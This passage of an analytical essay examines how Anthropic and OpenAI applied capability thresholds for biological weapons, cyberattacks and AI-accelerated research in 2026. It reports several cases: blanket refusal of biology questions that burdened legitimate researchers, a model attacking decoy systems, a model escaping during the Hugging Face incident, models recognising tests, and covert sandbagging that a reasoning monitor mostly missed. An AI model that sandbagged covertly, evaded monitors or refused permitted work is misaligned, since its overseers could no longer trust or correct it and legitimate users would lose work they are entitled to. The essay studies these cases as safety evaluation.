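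Critics did not accept the second description. One, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new threshold strictly harder to reach and therefore a weakening of the policy. The old wording counted any significant help, while the new one counts only replacing a rare expert, which the critic says wrongly treats a shortage of such experts as an attacker's only obstacle. Another critic, in *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, also thinks the change made the threshold harder to reach, and doubts that Anthropic was right to skip new tests with human experts at the same time.

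The critics are right that this was more than a clarification. A model that makes an expert team twice as fast helps it significantly but does not replace anyone. The new definition is not "strictly harder" to meet, though, because it requires less harm. A model that could stand in for a specialist in developing a weapon as deadly as COVID-19 would meet the new definition but might not have met the old one, which required far more damage. The new wording also gives testers something more definite to look for. Nearly any good reference tool helps an expert team to some extent, and the old wording did not specify how much help was too much.

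Anthropic skipped the expert tests for Opus 4.8 on the grounds that the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below the threshold. Its evidence came from automated tests, including one in which the model predicts how well unfamiliar RNA sequences will perform. Anthropic had previously reported how closely the predicted ranking matched the true ranking for all the sequences, and on that measure Opus 4.8 was slightly ahead, at 0.786 against 0.768. Anthropic had since found that the best 5% of sequences distinguished recent models better, and on those Opus 4.8 was far behind, at −0.029 against 0.214. Anthropic's reason for preferring the newer measure is plausible, but its argument for skipping the expert tests depended partly on that choice.

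### Mythos 5 and the models after it

The first difficult case under the new definition came on 9 June 2026, two weeks after the definition took effect, when Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has added safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without them.

Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had crossed the lower threshold, and treated the model as if it had. It concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

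This time Anthropic used human experts. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of AI models, worked on catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. Seven chemists with the model and three with only the internet worked individually on a similar exercise. In a third exercise, six biologists paired with AI specialists had 16 hours to work on a beneficial problem, and independent experts judged whether the results were as good as a world-leading specialist's. Exercises this small can show what kinds of help a model gives, but they can't measure its effect with any precision. Even the trial with beginners, which had 153 participants, was too small.

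The chemistry experts rated the model's help at or near specialist level in a few areas, and occasionally close to world-leading. They and the exercise teams also found arithmetic errors, estimates that changed when they asked again, and plans that were too optimistic at first. For biology overall, Anthropic reasoned that the model was too weak at open-ended thinking and at recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class experts, though it thought replacement might now be possible in a few areas.

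Some of the tests used a version of the model that Anthropic had trained not to refuse. It still showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the dangerous tasks. Anthropic did not think this significantly affected its conclusions, but the finding is awkward because the decision was close.

Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams in developing novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". This sounds much like significant help, which was the old test, so Anthropic could plausibly have reached a different conclusion under the old wording. That isn't certain, because Anthropic did not say that the weapons would be far worse than COVID-19, and the old example was of a team with moderate resources. Anthropic's assurance that its past arguments would work under both definitions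 covered only earlier models.

For most users, the determination made little practical difference. If Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed, it planned to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It extended the protections anyway. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards*, it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because a dangerous task can look just like ordinary research. Blocked questions in Anthropic's own apps went to an older model, and Anthropic planned to give vetted researchers access to the full abilities. Much of the burden therefore fell on legitimate biologists, even though the model had officially not reached the threshold.

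The determination mattered more for protection against theft. Anthropic recommends that any developer with a model over the novel-weapons threshold make a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause such harm, even by stealing the model. It expects this to need security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. With Mythos 5, Anthropic kept its existing security and admitted that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of getting the model's abilities without safeguards. It did not think that such states were prioritising this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. If Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 crossed the threshold, this admission would have directly conflicted with its recommendation. It would not have broken a binding commitment, because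 Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

Anthropic has reached the same conclusion about its later models. In July, according to the system card for Claude Opus 5, it treated that model as over the lower threshold but not the higher one. On 1 September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, and it kept the same biological safeguards for the public version. It also wrote that the model has the lower capability, whereas it had previously written that it treated models as having it. If the change in wording was deliberate, Anthropic had now concluded what it had earlier assumed as a precaution. It also found that Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, does not reach the higher threshold.

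*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold, but the reviewers are less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Most of the case rests on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons, and Anthropic reported no independent check of its biological and chemical findings before release. The reviewers also question the test with RNA sequences. They estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so weak elicitation may have lowered its score.

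## Cybersecurity: OpenAI's High and Critical designations

In one respect, hacking is easier to test than biology. A company can have a model attack a real browser in an isolated laboratory and see whether it breaks in. If it does, that is strong evidence that the model has the ability. Even so, OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds contain no numbers. The company applied both of them in 2026, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High on 5 February and declaring Astra Critical on 1 September.

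### What the two levels mean

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about. A hardened system has extra defences, so an attacker may need several exploits in a row to get through.

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (15 April 2025), a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI describes the danger at this level as a much larger volume of the attacks that already happen.

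A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find zero-days of every severity level, and build working exploits for them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is that it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI worries that a single person could use such a model to break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own.

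People have to interpret nearly every important word in these definitions. "Many" could mean three systems or three hundred. Hardening comes in degrees, and only the word "reasonably" separates the targets in the High definition from those in the Critical one. "Without human intervention" leaves open whether a person may restart a model that is stuck, or point out that it has attacked the wrong version of a program. Even if a number replaced "many", someone would still have to choose which systems count, because twenty obscure programs may matter less than one popular browser.

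### A precaution in February

In January, before the model came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the next updates to Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would reach High for the first time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. He said OpenAI would begin with restrictions to stop people from using the model for crime, and later put more effort into helping people fix vulnerabilities. Altman argued for releasing such models quickly, because defenders needed to make software more secure before stronger models arrived.

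As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it released the model on 5 February. Its tests for that level included an internal set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text, and CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. By September, models were scoring at or near the maximum on both, and OpenAI had retired the tests, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

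OpenAI apparently never established whether February's model qualified as High. In September it still described the model as the first it had "treated as" High. By then the question had little practical importance, because OpenAI had kept the safeguards for later models. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* reports that the company extended them to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, in March.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

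On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, but gives no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stresses that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical.

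Twenty-five days later it did, and this time OpenAI named some of its evidence. It added more in the system card on 3 September, the day it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI put little trust in this result because it suspected contamination, meaning that the model had been exposed to the vulnerabilities during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability and succeeded by using a different one that it had memorized.

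OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. OpenAI scores the two tests differently, so the drop from 100% doesn't measure the contamination.

The table compares Astra with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released on 22 September and rated High. Astra's ExploitGym score is from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, and the other figures are from the system card.

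| Test | GPT-6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: known V8 vulnerabilities | 81.7% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, internal version: recent V8 vulnerabilities | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro: finding vulnerabilities in two JavaScript engines | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| ExploitGym: turning 869 known vulnerabilities into exploits | 22.1% | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

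Astra is clearly ahead, but the scores don't show where Critical begins. OpenAI gives cut-offs for its biology tests in the same system card, such as 31% on one set of virology questions, where Astra scored 55.78%. Its discussion of the cyber tests contains no cut-offs. If a future model exploited 15% of the recent vulnerabilities, it would be well above GPT-6 Sol and well below Astra, and outsiders could not predict its rating.

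OpenAI kept GPT-6 Sol below Critical mainly because it performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already rated High. This comparison is a sensible shortcut, but it only works when a new model resembles an earlier one.

The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, along with the source code for both and some standard research tools, and told it to break in. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could divide its work among up to 64 subagents.

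After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of the browser's protections and could run its own code on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

Whether Astra did this "without human intervention" depends on whether the experts' second request counts as intervention. The experts gave no technical help, but they did notice the problem, as an attacker presumably would have once the attack failed on a real target. OpenAI's summary of the threshold is looser than the definition. In September it wrote that Astra could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". A model that occasionally needs help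 would fit that description, but arguably not the framework's definition.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. On its test of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI also reports that its own experts succeeded against targets it calls hardened, but it doesn't explain why the results differ. Irregular may have allowed the model less time or used a stricter definition of "fully hardened".

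A strict reader could have used this evidence to keep Astra at High, since OpenAI's experts had shown complete attacks on only two products, which is hardly "many". But Irregular's results covered several other kinds of system, and a model that can break into a browser and an operating system in a day or two each can probably break into other systems too. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. That seems right, because compiling a longer list of broken systems would have taken time and probably wouldn't have changed which safeguards the model needed.

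OpenAI's only explanation for changing its mind between August and September is that it gathered more evidence and ran more evaluations. The attacks on real software are the most likely reason, since they come closest to what the definition describes, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this without scores from August.

In November OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. The model also helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These are counts of flaws, but the definition depends on the number of systems, so someone would still have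 to judge whether two products are "many".

### Whether OpenAI halted development

In cybersecurity too, OpenAI's 2025 guideline for Critical models is to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The framework has an appendix on protections for High models but no equivalent for Critical ones. OpenAI meant to close this gap and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before OpenAI had updated it.

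OpenAI stopped a good deal of work in July and August. Some of it was reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and its posts of 7 August and 1 September.

| When | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What continued or resumed |
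|---|---|---|
| After the attack on Hugging Face in July | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and some RL training for two weeks | Code execution, fairly soon, by a more limited route |
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Work that met them |
| 18 August | The largest planned RL run, and many other jobs awaiting security upgrades | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
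| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large RL run |

The attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, had prompted the two-week pause. The later restrictions on Astra were more closely tied to the framework. They were not a complete halt, because smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra four days before it announced the Critical designation.

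OpenAI can argue that the instruction to halt never took effect, because it had not determined that Astra was Critical until 1 September, and by then it believed its safeguards were adequate. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and OpenAI added them in August. Stopping only the work that fell short of the new requirements serves much of the purpose of a halt with less disruption. A complete halt would have stopped the tests that OpenAI needed to decide whether Astra was Critical.

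It is harder to argue that OpenAI specified a Critical standard. The September post describes what the company did for Astra, and the system card publicly summarizes the internal Safeguards Report, but neither sets out a general standard that the next Critical model could pass or fail. OpenAI also writes the standard itself and decides when it is finished, so it could meet the literal terms of the instruction by halting for a single afternoon.

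Since then, OpenAI has held work back for reasons other than a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The 2025 framework does not require a pause after an incident, so management's judgement has sometimes been stricter than the written rule.

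### The safeguards OpenAI declared sufficient

On 1 September OpenAI also declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's standard for release. The safeguards had to cover both misuse by people and harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse misuse more reliably. It refused 91.5% of the time on a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models had written these prompts to trick earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI ran the test with its other protections switched off, so the figure measures only the model's own refusals. Four outside companies then attacked the model with its safeguards on and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search, which had the advantage of access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard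 policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI added protections against them.

Much of the remaining protection depends on who gets access, so vetting users matters as much as refusing requests. With its default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that a flaw is real. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI admits that its limits on people outside the programme will block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

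To test how the model behaves on its own, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents had been running when they attacked Hugging Face. It planted a decoy system near each task to see whether a model would attack the decoy instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoy in 56% of the tests, and Astra never tried.

This is a large improvement, but it may not hold outside the test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It advised readers to read the results alongside the evidence that the model sometimes recognizes it is being tested. In simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed this recognition in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

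Monitoring is the second layer of defence, and Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. It caught nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to underperform covertly. This matters less for the Critical designation than for findings that a model is below a threshold, such as OpenAI's finding that Astra is not High in AI self-improvement.

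The company evidently accepted Astra's 91.5% refusal rate as one layer of protection among several, but it has not published pass marks, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have accepted 80%.

### The framework's rewrite

OpenAI said on 18 August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. It wanted to combine monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security across training and release, and to account better for future models and the environments they work in.

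The attack on Hugging Face shows why the old text was not enough. It happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, and during testing, whereas most of the framework's procedure leads up to a release. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later tested past safeguards and found that the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but those protections did not apply in the research environment.

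As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework. Its November post describes parts of the new process, including safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. At each stage, staff judge whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it has access to.

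It is therefore unclear whether the new version will have more numbers. The numbers OpenAI has announced since August are mostly about how it reacts to worrying activity. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. These time targets are easier to check than words like "many" or "hardened", at least for people inside the company, but they don't help anyone decide whether a model is Critical.

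A more ambitious number may come from a proposal OpenAI made to the whole industry around the beginning of December. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI wants leading developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. To measure progress, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It considers perplexity the closest thing to an IQ score for models.

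Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute and track it throughout training. Like effective compute, though, it reflects a model's general progress and might not show a jump in hacking ability, so someone would still have to test the model on real targets and decide what the results meant.

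## AI research: Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a number, unlike OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds, which depend on words such as "many" and "hardened". Anthropic can reach the threshold by making two years of progress in one year. The number made the debate in the autumn of 2026 more specific but didn't settle it. Estimates of Anthropic's pace ranged from about 1.4 times to about twice the earlier rate, and the company based its eventual decision partly on what it expected from future models.

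Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress is modest compared with what some researchers fear. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, estimating that automation could make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. The threshold is at the bottom of that range, so it works as an early warning of faster progress.

### From a multiple of compute to two years in one

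Anthropic first expressed the threshold in effective compute. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2 of its policy (October 2024 to February 2026), the danger was a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning two years of average progress within one year. At Anthropic's average of around 35-fold a year, two years of growth multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or 1,225, which the company rounded to 1,000. Doubling the yearly multiple to 70-fold would amount to only about 1.2 years of progress, because growth compounds from year to year.

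The result depends heavily on what the average includes, although the definition looked precise. Anthropic estimated 11.8-fold yearly growth for training compute and algorithms alone, which would give a factor of about 140 over two years. The 35-fold figure presumably also includes improvements made after pretraining.

Version 2.0 had a second, less demanding test for AI research, which was whether a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic made the two tests separate levels, each with its own safeguards. A model could then meet the entry-level test without reaching the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

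In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced effective compute with two years of "AI progress", which version 3.1 limited to progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. By November 2026, when version 3.4 was in force, there were two ways to meet the threshold, according to Zinner. One was for a model to be able to do the work of all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive price. The other was for Anthropic to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline rate.

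Anthropic still has to make several judgements before it can say that a doubling counts. To set the baseline, it has to estimate how fast it would progress without significant help from AI and identify the fastest progress it has ever sustained without such help. The doubling counts only if automation, as opposed to extra staff or computers, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and the trend looks likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

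### Why doubled productivity falls short of doubled progress

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's research project takes ten weeks. People spend six weeks writing code and analysing results, and four waiting for computers to run experiments. The company's models gain 10 points a year on some index, 5 from better methods developed in these projects and 5 from larger training runs.

If AI makes the researchers twice as productive, their work takes three weeks instead of six, but the experiments still take four. A project now takes seven weeks, so the company finishes about 1.43 times as many in a year. Better methods contribute 7.1 points instead of 5, larger training runs still contribute 5, and the total rises from 10 points to 12.1. The table shows the same calculation for larger gains.

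| Researchers' productivity | Length of a project | Points gained per year | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 weeks | 10 | 1.0 |
| Doubled | 7 weeks | 12.1 | 1.2 |
| Twelve times higher | 4.5 weeks | 16.1 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 4 weeks | 17.5 | 1.75 |

In this example, the company can't double its progress by making its researchers more productive alone, no matter how productive they become. It would also need faster or better experiments. AI might help with both, for instance by making the code more efficient or suggesting experiments people wouldn't have thought of. But the example assumes every project is worth as much as the last, and good ideas may get harder to find.

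Anthropic called the clarification in version 3.1 minor and said it did not significantly change the policy's substance. The clarification may match what Anthropic had always meant, but the two readings give very different answers. Some Anthropic staff were reporting doubled productivity before the company wrote version 3.0.

### Staff surveys in place of saturated tests

Those reports came from surveys that Anthropic used to judge the older threshold, which was about replacing an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also had tests for this, but they had become almost too easy for its models. *wunan's shortform* quotes a critic of one Anthropic system card, apparently the one for Claude Opus 4.5, who complained that every AI research test in it was close to saturation.

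High scores on short tasks that a computer can mark were not enough to show that the model could do a junior researcher's job. A junior researcher also has to notice when a result looks wrong, for example, and keep a project going for months. It was reasonable for Anthropic to ask the people who worked with the model every day whether it could do those things.

According to the critic, heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. The critic suspected that these figures were inflated, but thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration. Another commenter on the same page rejected the figures outright, citing a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. If people do overestimate, the true speed-up is less alarming than the reported one, but the survey is also less useful for ruling anything out,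 since nobody knows how far off the answers are.

Anthropic again relied on a survey when it cleared Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It also used internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of this evidence was not public.

In its May review of the case, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and how finely its questions divided the possible answers. A small sample alone can be a serious problem. If a company asks 15 users whether a model could replace a junior researcher and all of them say no, as many as 18% of all users might still say yes, at 95% confidence.

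METR's most important criticism may be that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A model that can't replace anyone may still help everyone work faster, and asking whether it can replace people won't reveal that. By November METR had concluded that Anthropic was speeding up in roughly this way.

Two weeks after it cleared Opus 4.6, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, with doubled progress as the threshold. The new threshold depended on how fast models were improving rather than on what staff thought of a model, so it was closer to the danger the policy addresses. Anthropic also no longer had to say whether a model could replace a junior researcher, just as that was becoming hard to deny with confidence.

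### How to calculate the acceleration

With a capability index, an analyst can measure the doubling by counting progress in years at the earlier pace. The analyst plots each model's score against time and chooses a date when the pace may have changed (METR used October 2025). The analyst fits one straight line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it. The slope of each line is the points gained per year, and the acceleration is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

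In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas illustrates this with an invented index that rises by 15 points a year at first and by 30 points a year later. The ratio is 2, so the company now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows how the answer changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
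|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's example | 15 | 30 | 2.0 |
| The earlier period was unusually slow, and 20 points a year would be normal | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| A single jump that won't recur contributed 9 of the later points | 15 | 21 | 1.4 |
| The analyst leaves out the newest models, which have not been released | 15 | 25 | 1.7 |

The choice of date for each model also matters, because a company may finish a model months before releasing it. Using release dates for older models and completion dates for unreleased ones would make recent growth look faster than it was.

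### What METR found

In its assessment of 5 November, METR applied this method to Anthropic's own index and got an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also tried different statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across these variations. Almost all of them gave a result of around two, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves).

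METR judged from the index and other evidence, including the large part of the evidence that Anthropic redacted, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez writes that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

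The timing fits this account fairly well. The index began to rise faster around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but Claude was not yet doing much research on its own. Anthropic rates its AI research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that less than 1% of the work was at that level in February 2026 and 26% in August. If AI caused much of the acceleration before then, it must have done so mainly by helping people. Anthropic's staff told METR the same about the acceleration as a whole.

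### Twelve times as productive

METR also collected much larger numbers from staff. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said AI made them around 12 times as productive on average. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They came from informal Slack polls, and people had put little effort into them. METR also pointed out that an individual's improvement is not the same as the whole company speeding up. In the invented example above, researchers who were 12 times as productive made the company only 1.6 times as fast.

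Such a question is also hard to answer well. People have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, but they might never have attempted much of it otherwise. One researcher told METR that people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Someone who tests ten ideas in the time it used to take to test one may feel ten times as productive. But if they would have picked the best idea first anyway, the other nine tests added little.

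METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubled pace of progress, which seems a fair use of them. The responses make it hard to believe that AI doesn't help Anthropic's researchers, but they can't distinguish a 1.5-fold acceleration from a 2.5-fold one.

### Objections to the estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the index shows an acceleration of only about 1.4. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run than earlier models did, and Ord thinks this gave them a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, the later slope is much less steep, as in the invented example where 9 points came from a single jump.

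thezvi accepts that the public models alone could support a story of this kind, with a step up at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. But METR also had scores for three newer models that Anthropic had not released, and thezvi thinks the story no longer works once those are on the graph. These models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9.

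The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a different reply. He said the index wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. That is fair to METR, but anyone who wants to check the conclusion still has only the index to go on.

Another difficulty is that the acceleration is 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Rodriguez describes the first possibility as Anthropic catching up with its rivals. If that happened, some of the apparent acceleration would probably fade once Anthropic had caught up, and the acceleration would be weaker evidence that AI is improving AI.

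The index also covers only tasks that are easy to mark. METR thinks this could exaggerate improvement, because models may be getting better at such tasks faster than at messier work. But the index could also miss some progress. Rodriguez notes that scores in mathematics haven't accelerated much, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

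The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies these risks, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and said he had been seriously wrong. The report persuaded informed readers, though most of them were judging the same partial evidence.

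### Whether 1.9 meets the conditions

If METR is right that the pace is 1.9 times what it was and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, whether this counts as a doubling depends on which baseline Anthropic uses. If the baseline is the historical pace, the difference between 1.9 and 2 hardly matters, given the uncertainty.

The policy also asks Anthropic to compare its progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI. AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and other causes for 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 times its old pace, and the total acceleration of 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. For AI to double the pace Anthropic would have without it, the total acceleration would have to be nearly 2.7, which is just inside METR's 95% interval.

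Anthropic may not intend this strict reading. The company requires only that automation plausibly account for what Zinner summarizes as a "substantial part" of the doubling, which implies that other causes can supply the rest. On this looser reading, METR's 80% is more than enough, and even 50% might be enough. The policy allows both readings, and the choice between them matters more than whether the measured figure is 1.9 or 2.0.

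It is even harder to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no sign that shortages of computing power, data or ideas for better algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its assessment. METR regards further acceleration as a significant risk, though not necessarily a likely one.

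### "Less than a factor of 2" and 1.97

Anthropic had already made these judgements in August, in a Risk Report covering its models as of 15 July. In the public version, it wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

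METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. This is consistent with the public statement, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure such things to within 0.03, and readers of the public version couldn't tell whether Anthropic meant 1.97 or 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which is some defence of its wording but doesn't explain why it shouldn't have told readers how close the estimate was to 2.

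METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also says the models had plausibly crossed the threshold at the time, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. The models could have crossed the threshold while the risk was still low, because a threshold that works as an early warning should be crossed before the risk becomes high.

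The causes of the acceleration may explain part of Anthropic's answer in August. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, though it believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. If AI contributed too little to the acceleration, even a doubling would not have met the policy's conditions. But the definition Zinner describes also covers a doubling that Anthropic merely expects. With an estimate so close to 2 and models doing more of the research each month, it is hard to see why Anthropic would not have expected a doubling soon.

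### The determination in November

Anthropic's published view changed over the next few weeks. The table shows the changes across the company's system cards and the prospectus for its stock market listing, using details from thezvi and Zinner.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Progress is at least 1.5 times as fast |
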